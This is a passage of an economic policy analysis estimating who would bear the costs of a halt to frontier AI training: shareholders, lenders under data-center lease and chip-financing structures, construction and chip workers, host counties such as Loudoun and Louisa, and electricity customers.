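Amodei published his call to pace the frontier on Saturday, September 12, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, soon endorsed it. On Monday the S&P 500 fell by 0.5%, the Nasdaq by 0.6% and Nvidia by 3.4%, according to Choe's Associated Press report, *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). Chip shares as a group fell further. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, closed down 5.86%, according to *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 金融界. Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) had already reported a fall of almost 6% that morning.

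If investors had previously thought a halt very unlikely, and if it would cost chip makers 56% of their value, the fall implies that they raised its probability by about 10 percentage points:

5.86% ÷ 56.2% = 10.4 points

But we can't work out both the probability and the loss from one price change. If a halt would cost chip makers only 30% of their value, the same fall implies that the probability of a halt rose by 20 points. Even if a halt would wipe them out, the probability would have to have risen by about 6 points, which is a lot for one weekend. Donald Trump dismissed the need for restraint, and Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the laboratories weren't really slowing down until they announced a moratorium on training. Much of the fall probably reflected fear of a milder slowdown, or had nothing to do with Amodei.

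Other news also hurt shares that day. Oil rose above $105 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds briefly reached 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates that week. An event study subtracts the change in share prices that would have happened anyway. If chip shares usually move twice as much as the S&P 500, the general decline accounts for about 1 percentage point of the 5.86% fall, leaving 4.9 points.

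A fall of that size was also fairly common for chip shares. The index dropped 7.9% on June 23 (The Star, *Wall St falls on chip selloff, AI spending fears*, 2026) and another 5.3% three days later (Reuters, *S&P 500 slips as chip stocks fall on AI spending concerns*, 2026). 金融界 calls the September fall the largest since July 1, so a comparable fall must have happened then.

The shares that rose are better evidence. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta gained between 1% and 2% that morning. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks ended the day more than 13% higher. Choe reports gains of 5% to 8% for Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe, whose shares had fallen earlier because investors feared competition from AI. A slowdown in AI explains that pattern, unlike expensive oil and rising interest rates.

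The gains at the hyperscalers conflict with McCluskey's model, in which they lose a third of their value. Luria explained that they could stop building data centers and "just digest what they have". Revenue would continue while spending fell, as happened at Amazon when it cut back on warehouses after the pandemic. That makes sense for a slowdown, but under a strict halt the hyperscalers could also lose years of growth in their cloud business. Other analysts doubted that spending would fall at all. Dan Ives expected Meta and other developers to use the time to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, in which case part of the leaders' loss would be a transfer to their rivals.

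### The $3 trillion fall in November

A larger fall came on November 5, two days after Democrats won control of Congress and candidates critical of data centers did well in several states. The S&P 500 fell by 4.36%, losing nearly $3 trillion in value, and the Nasdaq fell by 5.52% (Stevenson 2026, *How midterm stock market rout compares with previous crashes*). Nvidia lost 9% and Broadcom 10%. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) puts the loss for the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, at $2.5 trillion. The two dollar figures overlap because many companies belong to both indexes.

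Trump blamed the voters, but MacCarthy and Klaus call that account revisionism. They think investors had mainly realized that AI revenue would not justify the spending on data centers, and they cite Gartner's October forecast of a huge revenue shortfall and the 17% fall in CoreWeave's shares the following week.

The timing partly supports them. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) shows AI shares dragging the Nasdaq down 2.6% in one day, almost two weeks before the vote. Ya Libnan's *Investors wipe $2.5 trillion off Nasdaq as blue tsunami prompts AI fears* (2026) reports five falls of more than 500 points since mid-October. After November 5, the Nasdaq stood 11.9% below its October record, which means it was already almost 7% below the day before, more than half of the total decline.

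Markets also reacted oddly to the election itself. On November 4, with the results known, the S&P 500 rose by 1.6%, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average had its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the same day, the power company Vistra fell by 14% and Vertiv, which supplies data centers, by 13%, because investors feared moratoriums on construction. Chip makers' shares fell a day later, after Asian markets had fallen overnight and some technology companies had reported weak earnings.

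Politics may have contributed to the earlier declines even though there were already doubts about revenue, since investors could have seen the Democratic victory coming. In the formula, q may have risen for weeks before the vote. The two causes also reinforced each other. A company that needs new loans every few months suffers more from a construction delay if lenders already doubt its revenue. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) lists high borrowing costs and fears of a bubble alongside the election. The election probably explains why Vistra and Vertiv fell when they did, while existing doubts help explain why the wider fall was so large. AI shares were still falling on November 19 amid worries that the boom might be over, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026).

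The $3 trillion is a poor estimate of what a training halt would cost, because voters and governors were threatening to stop the construction of data centers, which serve inference as well as training. Companies could still train models on installed chips under a construction ban, and a training halt might not stop construction.

### Who owns the shares

Most American families would lose something. The Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances found that 58% owned shares, often through funds and retirement accounts. Under McCluskey's central estimate, a worker with $50,000 in a fund that follows the S&P 500 would be down $13,900 at first and $8,800 after a year. A retiree who sells shares to pay the rent couldn't wait for a recovery the way a 35-year-old could. The wealthiest tenth of households would bear most of the dollar losses, though, because they own nearly 90% of household-held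 shares.

A traditional pension fund promises members a fixed pension, so a fall in share prices doesn't immediately reduce what they receive. If a state fund holds $50 billion of American shares and they fall by 27.8%, it loses $13.9 billion. Taxpayers, including those who own no shares, may have to cover the loss through higher contributions.

Foreign investors own roughly a fifth of American shares, and foreign companies are heavily exposed too. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese company that is one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell by 10.7% on September 14, partly because Altman had also said OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027. Because SoftBank owns part of OpenAI, adding its loss to a fall in OpenAI's value would count some of the same loss twice. Sunil (2026), in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*, reports falls of more than 6% at SK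 Hynix, a South Korean chip maker, and more than 5% at ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines.

Founders have the most concentrated holdings. Stevenson reports that Musk lost an estimated $113 billion in two days in November, about an eighth of his fortune, and still had $785 billion.

After Anthropic's stock market flotation, its founders, staff and earlier investors, including Amazon and Google, still owned nearly all of the company. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, and the price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the whole company at about $1.75 trillion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026). These figures imply about 18 billion shares in total, so the new investors bought a little over 5% of the company.

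If a halt then cut the value by 69%, as in McCluskey's table, the loss would be about $1.2 trillion, including some $66 billion on the new shares. The price would be about $30, so someone who had paid $83 would have lost almost two-thirds of the money, while an employee who had received shares when they were worth $10 would still have three times that amount. Both would have $67 a share less than they would have had without the halt.

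### Why a fall in market value is neither a social cost nor a sum owed

Some of what shareholders lose goes to customers and competitors. Share prices can also fall without any loss of output. In McCluskey's model, the $7.3 trillion that shareholders lose and regain within a year is due to panic and changing interest rates.

A fall in share prices can also be smaller than the cost to society. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $5 billion and save its users $20 billion. A halt takes $5 billion from shareholders but costs society $25 billion. If the model would also do $40 billion of damage to people with no stake in the company, the halt leaves society $15 billion better off, though shareholders still lose $5 billion.

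The fall in share price has other defects as a measure of what a government should pay. The chip share in the earlier example traded at $94.40 because investors already saw a 10% chance of a halt, so someone who bought it at that price received a $5.60 discount for taking the risk. A payment of the full $56 would exceed that buyer's loss of $50.40. Shares also change hands. If an owner sells for $60 when a halt begins to look likely, and the price falls to $44 when it becomes law, the seller has borne most of the loss, but a payment to whoever owns the share on the day of enactment would go to the buyer.

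The choice of date could matter as much as the choice of owner. Before its IPO, Anthropic lowered the valuation it sought from $2 trillion to between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion, according to MacCarthy and Klaus. Terrats reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Fortune, December 2026) that the shares fell below $83 within a week of the sale. By December 4, they stood about 45% above that price. The company's value thus rose from less than $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in roughly two weeks, with no halt in force.

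Finally, a promise of compensation would change the share price. If investors expected the government to refund half of a $56 loss per share, the price would fall by only about $28, and an official who took that fall as the full loss would underestimate it by half.

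## Debt, leases and supply contracts: how losses reach lenders and suppliers

A company has to pay its lenders before its shareholders, so lenders lose money only after losses have wiped out the shareholders' stake. In AI, that stake can be small. Many data centers belong to a *special-purpose vehicle*, a separate company that owns one asset, borrows against it and has no other income.

### One dollar of rent

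Suppose an AI developer pays a cloud company $1.00 in rent. The cloud company spends 20 cents on power and staff, pays 60 cents to the vehicle that owns the equipment, and keeps 20 cents. The vehicle pays 50 cents to its lenders and has 10 cents left for its owners. A halt then lowers market rents by 47%, as in the campus example, so the same computing rents for 53 cents.

| Who bears the 47 cents | Developer keeps paying | Developer fails, hyperscaler re-lets | Developer fails, neocloud re-lets |
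|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud company's owners | 0 | 47 | 20 |
| Vehicle's owners | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lenders | 0 | 0 | 17 |

A developer that can pay bears the whole loss until its contract ends, because it still pays $1.00 for computing worth 53 cents. If the developer goes bankrupt, the cloud company must find another customer at the lower price. A hyperscaler can cover the gap from its other businesses. A neocloud with no reserves covers its running costs, pays the remaining 33 cents to the vehicle and defaults, leaving the lenders 17 cents short.

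Those lenders often invest other people's savings. Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, points out that private credit firms, which lend outside the banking system, manage money for retirement accounts, life insurers and pension funds. An insurer's capital absorbs losses before its customers do. If an insurer has $100 billion of investments and owes customers $92 billion, it can lose $2.5 billion on AI loans and still pay every annuity, but it would lose almost a third of its $8 billion of capital.

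### Hyperion: what happens if Meta leaves

Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana shows how much a strong tenant can protect lenders. In October 2025, Meta sold 80% of the project to funds run by Blue Owl, a private credit firm. A vehicle called Beignet Investor borrowed $27.3 billion to build the two-gigawatt campus, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. The investment manager PIMCO bought some of the bonds, and Fortune (2025) reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them.

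Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that debt makes up about 90% of the project's value. The borrowed money probably covers only the buildings and power connections, since those would cost about $27 billion at $13 billion a gigawatt. In that case, Meta itself would bear any loss on the chips.

The leases begin in 2029 and last four years each, and Meta can renew them for up to 20 years in total. Meta puts its initial commitment at $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year. The personal blog findvalue23, summarizing S&P's analysis in *Study*, says Meta must pay full rent even if construction is late, in return for later credits, and must cover costs above 105% of the budget.

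Four years of rent would repay little of the debt. At the bonds' interest rate of 6.58%, equal payments over 20 years would be about $2.5 billion a year, and the vehicle would still owe about $24 billion after four years. Meta therefore gave a *residual-value guarantee*, a promise to make up the difference if it leaves and the property is worth less than an agreed amount. That amount starts at about $28 billion and declines over time.

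Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed amount is $24 billion, and a halt has made remote campuses so unattractive that Hyperion is worth only $14 billion. Meta pays the $10 billion difference, the bondholders get their money back, and Blue Owl's funds and Meta lose their stakes. The bondholders lose money only if Meta can't pay or doesn't have to. Meta could afford to pay, since its maximum exposure to the venture is $45.99 billion and its profit in the first quarter of 2026 alone was $26.8 billion.

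It is less clear whether Meta would have to pay. Meta describes the guarantee as a capped payment for the first 16 years of operations, due only under certain conditions. A government order to close the campus might lead to a dispute about those conditions. Meta records no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable. According to IFR, a bond-market publication, S&P also gives the guarantee zero value in its view of the accounting.

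A halt from 2027 to 2029 might cost Hyperion's bondholders nothing, because Meta could not decline its first lease renewal until 2033. But other projects now share this design, including a campus in El Paso for which Meta and BlackRock agreed on $12.5 billion of debt, four-year leases and a similar guarantee. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate that hyperscalers have $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion does not appear on their balance sheets.

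### Neoclouds and guarantees from suppliers

Lenders to neoclouds also depend mainly on the tenant. *How the GPU Became Collateral*, a blog post by the venture investor Wing, compares loans to CoreWeave secured on the same kind of chips. The loans' interest rates differed by up to 3.25 percentage points, depending on how creditworthy CoreWeave's customers were and how long their contracts ran. SemiAnalysis finds that most banks still rely on a highly rated customer or guarantor and have few tools for estimating what a used chip will be worth. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, specialist computing companies have borrowed about $35 billion directly against chips and other assets, compared with a rough estimate of $200 billion for private credit.

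When a customer's promise to buy computing isn't enough, a supplier sometimes promises to buy it too. Through 2032, Nvidia must buy computing that CoreWeave cannot sell to others, under a $6.3 billion contract, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a larger case, in which investors committed $34.5 billion to a vehicle that buys Google-designed AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Lenders of $30 billion are repaid first, and Broadcom, which profits when customers install these chips, guarantees up to a reported $29 billion of that debt. Lenders of the other $4.5 billion are repaid second and have no guarantee. They receive 8.5% interest, while most of the first group receive 5.75%.

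Suppose Anthropic defaults when the vehicle owes the full $34.5 billion, and the equipment would have been worth that much without a halt. If the halt has cut its value by 27%, a sale raises $25.2 billion, Broadcom pays $4.8 billion and the second group loses everything. If the cut is 47%, Broadcom pays $11.7 billion. The first group is safe unless the equipment becomes almost worthless or Broadcom can't pay.

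A supplier's guarantee is less reliable in a halt because the halt would also weaken the supplier. Broadcom would lose orders for new chips just as it had to pay for the old ones. Google has more varied sources of income, so it is a safer guarantor for the $15.2 billion of loans behind five data centers that Anthropic will use. Google backs the rent that Fluidstack, the intermediary between Anthropic and the landlords, owes on those data centers.

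### Orders for computing, chips and memory

Many losses would start with commitments to buy goods and services that suppliers haven't delivered yet. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $237.67 billion of commitments it could not cancel, mostly for cloud computing, servers, networks and data centers. About $90 billion of that is due in 2026 and 2027. Meta also had $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and in April it signed contracts that added $24 billion of commitments.

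If such a promise holds, the buyer bears the loss for years, and the supplier starts losing sales when the buyer doesn't order again. Suppliers often also ask for security. Meta has placed $5 billion in escrow, where it can't freely use the money, until it completes the purchases under one agreement.

The most exposed company is often one in the middle of the supply chain that must pay its suppliers even if its customers cancel. Suppose a chip designer has $20 billion of orders and has committed $10 billion to factories and parts makers to fill them. If its customers cancel, it still owes the $10 billion and can recover only what the parts sell for. If the designer can cancel too, the loss passes to factories that have already bought machines.

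A promise to buy a fixed quantity of memory chips only partly protects the maker unless the contract also fixes the price. Suppose a buyer has promised to take a million units when the price is $500, and a halt lowers the price to $300. The buyer bears the $200 million loss if the contract fixed the price, but the memory maker bears it if the price follows the market, even though it sells every unit.

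### If a government bans the activity

Three kinds of clause would matter most. A *force majeure* clause excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from doing what it promised. A *change-of-law* clause determines who bears the cost of new legislation, and a *termination* clause lets a party end the contract, sometimes for a fee. Their effect would depend on whether the government forbids training or orders data centers to switch off.

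Under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, CoreWeave may suspend service for as long as a binding demand from its regulator requires. OpenAI then owes no fees for the missing service, unless its own breach of the contract was the sole cause. A shutdown order would therefore put the loss on CoreWeave and soon affect its lenders too. A CoreWeave loan agreement on the website of Boardroom Alpha, a financial data company, refers to this contract.

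A ban on training alone probably wouldn't trigger that clause, because CoreWeave could still supply the chips. OpenAI would have to keep paying for computing it could use only for inference, unless another clause excused it from paying. Courts are generally reluctant to release a customer from a contract just because something it bought has become less useful.

Meta has weaker protection as a CoreWeave customer. Under its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, CoreWeave may suspend service without liability if a government orders it to, and the suspension clause does not cancel Meta's fees. A government order could therefore leave CoreWeave's customers with different bills.

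Landlords who plan to sell bonds try to limit tenants' rights to end their leases. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by Clifford Chance, a law firm that advised on Hyperion's financing, recommends giving tenants no right to leave at will. Any right to leave after prolonged force majeure should apply to only part of the site and require a fee large enough to cover the debt. Power cuts should reduce the rent by a limited amount and never end the lease. Where the tenant has no credit rating and no hyperscaler fully supports it, bondholders keep more of the risk.

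A recent dispute is a partial test of whether data center tenants would still owe rent during a halt. Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of its New Mexico data center because the electricity was late. People familiar with the project's $18 billion loan told The Information that Oracle would owe rent even if the power never came, according to an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* ("Banks retreat, bonds sell at a discount"). They may have been giving the lenders' reading of the contract, and a court could disagree. A ban would also differ from a lack of power because the tenant could still use the building for something lawful.

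### Which borrowers looked fragile in October 2026

Lenders had become more cautious by then, even without a halt. In September, Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) described investors competing for bonds from banks and industrial companies but being wary of those from AI companies. Baird-Remba's *AI bond deluge tests credit market’s appetite* (2026) found credit strategists worried that years of poorly announced AI borrowing were straining investors' portfolios.

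Riskier borrowers had to offer investors more. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data center for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar and promised 7.875% interest. Wallstreetcn reports that all four high-yield (low-rated) data center bonds since July had sold below face value, compared with three of the ten before them. Société Générale and two large Japanese banks had also become choosier about data center loans. Borrowing had become so expensive that some projects were close to the break-even point.

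By October 29, some AI bonds and loans yielded more than 10%, according to 金融界, and banks were finding it harder to pass the risk to insurers. The cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Broadcom and SpaceX against default had risen to levels more common for poorly rated borrowers. Elon Musk warned that hundreds of neoclouds could fail, though his company SpaceX competes with them in renting out computing.

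A halt would probably hurt neoclouds and small developers first, because they have little other income and often need new loans to finish their projects. Broadcom's rising insurance cost is more worrying than its size suggests, because Broadcom's guarantee covers Anthropic's equipment. Meta is much stronger, but CleanSpark still faced the discount with Meta as its tenant.

Lenders were still lending, however. Large technology companies raised tens of billions of dollars in the last week of October. Citadel Securities had warned its clients about the risks but did not predict a credit crunch. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) predicted that borrowing might slow after the November elections but was unlikely to stop.

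### When losses become a recession

Ramzanali distinguishes a bust within the AI industry from a crash across the economy. In an industry bust, construction would stop, neoclouds would fail and shareholders would lose heavily. This would resemble the dot-com bust of 2000, when Silicon Valley lost 200,000 jobs; the country had a recession in 2001. An economy-wide crash would resemble 2008, when losses on housing weakened banks and nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs.

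Van Nieuwerburgh expects AI investment to equal 3.6% of American GDP a year, which is large enough to matter. According to a figure Ramzanali cites, AI-related investment accounted for over 90% of economic growth in the first half of 2025. That figure probably exaggerates the effect of losing the investment, because much of the money buys imported equipment.

On a rough calculation, if a halt cut this investment in half, and half of the lost spending would have gone abroad, American output would fall by 0.9%. The economy normally grows by 2% a year, so this alone would slow growth but not stop it. But in McCluskey's model, shares also lose $20 trillion in value at first. If American households bore $15 trillion of that loss and spent 3 cents less for each dollar lost, they would cut spending by $450 billion, or about 1.3% of GDP. Together, the two effects would push growth slightly below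 zero.

These figures leave out lower interest rates, which would reduce the harm, and any trouble in the credit system, which could make it much worse. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of AI loans, has borrowed $80 million to buy them, and must always fund at least 20% of their value with its own money. If the loans lose 10% of their value, the fund has only $10 million of its own left. That is enough to hold $50 million of loans, so it must quickly sell the other $40 million. Its sales lower prices further, and other funds may then have to sell too.

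An insurer that bought the same loans without borrowing could hold them and wait. How far losses spread therefore depends heavily on who holds the debt and how they paid for it, which is hard for outsiders to see. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh warns of this opacity but says it is premature to conclude that AI threatens the financial system as earlier credit booms did. The danger grows if banks lose so much capital that they lend less to builders, shops and other businesses unconnected to AI.

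### Emergency lending and compensation

In 2008, the American government provided trillions of dollars in loans, guarantees and purchases of securities. Some of that support served to stop a panic, which is a different purpose from compensating investors for losses.

Suppose a fund owes $90 million and owns bonds that will eventually pay $100 million, but panicked buyers offer only $70 million today. If a central bank lends the fund $90 million against the bonds, it can pay its debts, hold the bonds until they pay, and repay the loan with interest, at no loss to the public. Now suppose a halt has permanently reduced what the bonds will pay to $60 million. The same loan would cost the public $30 million, which would in effect compensate the fund's creditors.

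In the first week of a crisis, officials might not know which case they faced, especially with collateral as hard to value as used AI chips. They could lend less than the bonds' likely value, or take shares in return for help. Ramzanali opposes any bailout of AI companies, related technology firms or the financial firms that backed them, and would require any relief to include public benefits such as equity stakes. He also wants the government to turn stranded data centers into a public cloud.

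Refusing all help to financial firms could spread the panic to people who never invested in AI, so a government might still lend to firms that were solvent but short of cash. Ramzanali is also discussing a crash that investors caused by building too much. Investors would have a stronger argument for payment if the government had ordered the halt. But the government would know the date in advance and could have emergency loans ready that day, on terms that did not promise anyone the old value of their investment.

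## Workers, host regions and electricity customers

Most workers depend on one employer, and a county cannot swap its data centers for other assets. Losses much smaller than the trillions shareholders might lose could therefore badly hurt workers and county residents.

### Four kinds of jobs

AI researchers are the smallest and best-paid group. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, including salespeople and office staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculates that each worker costs the company an average of $107,000 a month. Much of that is probably paid in shares, which a halt would make less valuable.

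The leading developers together probably employ tens of thousands of people, only some of whom train models. If only the size of training runs were limited, those who train models could still work on experiments, products and safety research. The research limits in MIRI's draft treaty would end more jobs. Most researchers could find other work in software, though rarely at the same pay. Pretraining specialists would have the most trouble finding work, because every laboratory would stop needing them at once.

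Far more people build data centers. American spending on data center construction reached a yearly rate of $59.3 billion in May 2026, according to the contractors' association AGC. Another trade group, Associated Builders and Contractors, estimates that each extra $1 billion of construction creates demand for 3,450 jobs (Fortune, 2026). Together, these figures imply about 205,000 jobs. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) finds that construction jobs exposed to the buildout have grown by 216,000 since 2022, a similar number but a different measure.

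A builder's job normally ends when the building is finished, so these workers are used to moving on, and in 2026 they had plenty of other work available. Associated Builders and Contractors estimated that the industry needed 349,000 more workers that year, according to Fortune (2026), and Axios (2026) reported that oilfield companies around Dallas were losing skilled workers to AI and power projects. After a halt, most builders could probably stay in their trade but would lose the extra pay. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that advertised pay for hourly installation and maintenance jobs at data centers is 42%, or $10 an hour, higher than for similar jobs elsewhere. That implies about $34 an hour instead of $24, or $20,000 more over a full year. Part of the premium pays for hurried, complicated work, since some projects now take six months instead of two years, according to Fortune (2025).

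Apprentices are more vulnerable. Electricians train for four or five years, and Quartz points out that even without a halt, people starting now may qualify just as the busiest period of construction ends.

Permanent data center staff would mostly keep their jobs if inference continued, because the machines would still need technicians and guards. A halt would mainly slow hiring at new sites. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment in Data Centers Increased by More Than 60%* (2025) counts 501,000 workers in 2023, up from 306,000 in 2016, but its industry category also covers ordinary web hosting and data processing. Individual sites employ few permanent staff. Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, reports that Meta expects a little over 300 permanent employees in El Paso, compared with more than 4,000 workers at the peak of construction.

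Two studies also estimate how many local jobs data centers create. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* compares places that got a large data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it. The typical county gained 100 to 200 jobs, and wages did not change. An MIT study of 1,584 data centers, described in Corbett's *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs* (2026), found about 2.74 local jobs per megawatt, mostly after three to five years. At that rate, Meta's two-gigawatt Hyperion campus in Louisiana would bring about 5,500 jobs. But the data end in 2023, before the largest campuses opened, and the number of jobs probably doesn't grow in proportion to power. When Meta announced the Louisiana campus, officials expected at least 500 direct jobs, according to Axios (2025).

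Workers who make chips and chip-making equipment are harder to place in new jobs because their skills are much less valuable outside a few factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people, and the equipment maker ASML employs more than 40,000. Some workers' pay also depends directly on profits. In 2025, SK Hynix agreed to pay its staff 10% of its operating profit as bonuses. After a halt, these bonuses would shrink first. Layoffs would follow if orders stayed low, although the factories would still make chips for inference, phones and cars. If computing kept growing as in Plan A, chip makers would need more workers than they have now.

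### How long earnings losses last

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993) is the standard study of what happens to people after mass layoffs. It used Pennsylvania records from the 1970s and 1980s to compare workers who left companies that were cutting much of their workforce with workers who kept their jobs. Both groups had been with their employers for at least six years. The displaced workers' earnings began to fall before they left, and six years after leaving they still earned about 25% less than they would have otherwise. Those who found jobs at similar companies also lost a good deal.

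For a worker who would have earned $70,000 a year, a 25% loss adds up to $105,000 over six years. Unemployment insurance in most American states lasts up to 26 weeks. If it replaced half of the worker's pay for all 26 weeks, it would pay $17,500, or one-sixth of the loss.

Losing a job does more financial harm when unemployment is high. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) studied American men who had been with their employers for at least three years. Those who lost their jobs in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over the rest of their careers if unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. A halt that set off a recession could therefore double the harm to each displaced worker, as well as displacing more workers.

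Economists disagree about why the losses last. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) used records from Washington State and attributed more than half of the loss in hourly wages to workers losing an employer with whom they were a good match. Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023) found that in Germany much of the loss came from moving to companies that pay everyone less. The German explanation fits data center electricians well, because many would return to employers who pay $10 an hour less.

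The 25% figure probably overstates what most construction workers would lose, because they change sites often and few have worked for one contractor for years. It fits a chip engineer with 15 years at one factory better. This evidence is hard to apply to researchers, who could lose far more money than a Pennsylvania steelworker did and still be well off.

### Jobs for former weapons scientists

Some researchers would know how to build the systems that a halt forbids, and a country outside the agreement might offer to hire them. Governments had a similar worry in 1992, when the Soviet Union had just collapsed and its weapons laboratories could barely pay their staff. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994.

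Teams that included former weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the sponsoring governments chose which ones to fund. The center paid the scientists directly, so their institutes couldn't keep the money. By its own count, it eventually supported more than 70,000 scientists with over $800 million, an average of roughly $11,000 each.

The best evidence that such grants worked comes from *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005), a survey of 602 Russian scientists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were less willing. But people don't always do what they say in a survey, and the scientists who won grants may have differed from the others to begin with.

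In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) made a better comparison. She studied another program, funded by George Soros, that gave $500 to scientists whose publications passed a fixed threshold, and compared those just above the threshold with those just below it. The grants more than doubled the publications of scientists who narrowly qualified and made them more likely to stay in science.

Choosing the right people was hard. In 2007, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed 97 projects in a similar US Department of Energy program. More than half of the scientists on them had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. An earlier audit of the same program found that some recipients were still working on Russian weapons. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the Moscow center, which later moved to Kazakhstan.

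A center for AI researchers would face a different labor market from Russia's, where small grants could change lives because salaries had collapsed. Anthropic spends $11,000 on an average employee in about three days. Few AI researchers would be poor, so the center would have to offer work interesting enough to compete with a very high salary abroad. It would also need records of who had trained frontier models, or it might spend most of its money on people who posed little risk.

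### Two counties in Virginia

Loudoun County, near Washington, has one of the world's densest clusters of data centers. Its administrator said in 2025 that they generated 38% of the county's general fund revenue, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. Data centers make up 71% of business property, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). The county taxes land and buildings at $0.805 per $100 of value and data center equipment at $4.15, so it collects about five times as much tax on a server as on a house of the same assessed value.

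For this tax, Loudoun assesses computer equipment at a share of its original cost, starting at 50% in the first year and falling by 10 percentage points a year to 10%. A fall in the market price of chips therefore wouldn't immediately reduce the revenue, but it does depend on companies continuing to buy new equipment.

A company that buys $1 billion of servers every year and replaces them after five years would have equipment assessed at $1.5 billion and pay $62 million a year in tax on it. If it stopped buying and kept its old machines, it would pay $46 million after one year, $33 million after two and $21 million after four. If Loudoun's tax revenue from all its data centers fell by 27%, as this company's payments would in the first year, the general fund would lose about 10%.

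The actual loss would probably be smaller. Owners would still pay property tax on the buildings, and data centers this close to a large population are well suited to inference. But the county has used data center revenue to cut taxes and hire staff. To make up for any loss, it would have to raise the tax on homes or cut services.

Revenue from Virginia's new state tax on data centers would fall much faster. The tax is $0.011 per kilowatt-hour, according to Howard's *Virginia Should Not Balance Its Budget on One Industry*. A one-gigawatt campus would owe about $96 million if it ran all year and almost nothing if inspectors had switched it off.

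Louisa County, farther south, is at an earlier stage. Amazon announced in 2023 that it planned to invest $11 billion there by 2040. Campuses are still under construction, but the county has already cut a tax rate because of data center revenue. Cville Right Now quotes a defender of the projects as saying that the current campuses could eventually bring in more than the county's whole operating budget. A halt could leave such a county with finished buildings but few of the servers that were going to generate most of the tax revenue.

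Borrowing would make the shortfall worse. A county might expect $20 million a year from a new campus and borrow $100 million at 4% to build schools, which it would repay at $7.4 million a year for 20 years. If a halt left the campus half empty and it paid the county only $3 million a year, the county would have to find another $4.4 million a year, or about $290 from each of 15,000 households. Construction workers would also leave, and the county would lose their spending on rent and meals.

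Tax abatements, which are discounts that governments offer to attract companies, reduce these losses. If the county had waived 80% of the $20 million, it would have expected only $4 million a year and would have less to lose. Discounts on future taxes cost nothing if the equipment never arrives. For example, Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centers cost an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to Brookings, but a halt would not take any of that money from the state because the state never collected it. However, the county can't recover money it has already spent on roads and water pipes for a campus.

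Homeowners could lose too. Brookings finds that a first large data center raises home prices by 2% to 5%. If a halt reversed that increase, it would transfer wealth from owners to buyers.

Regions that lost coal mines have sometimes received public money for similar losses. Counties with data centers usually have one advantage over coal regions because few of their residents work in the data center industry.

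### Who pays for unused power plants and lines

Utilities build power plants and lines that last 30 years or more, and recover the cost gradually through customers' bills. If regulators judged the spending reasonable at the time, they usually let the utility keep charging customers for it even when the expected demand disappears. When a data center closes early, other customers can therefore end up paying for equipment built to serve it. For example, if that equipment costs $100 million a year and the utility has 500,000 remaining customers, they would each pay an average of $200 more a year.

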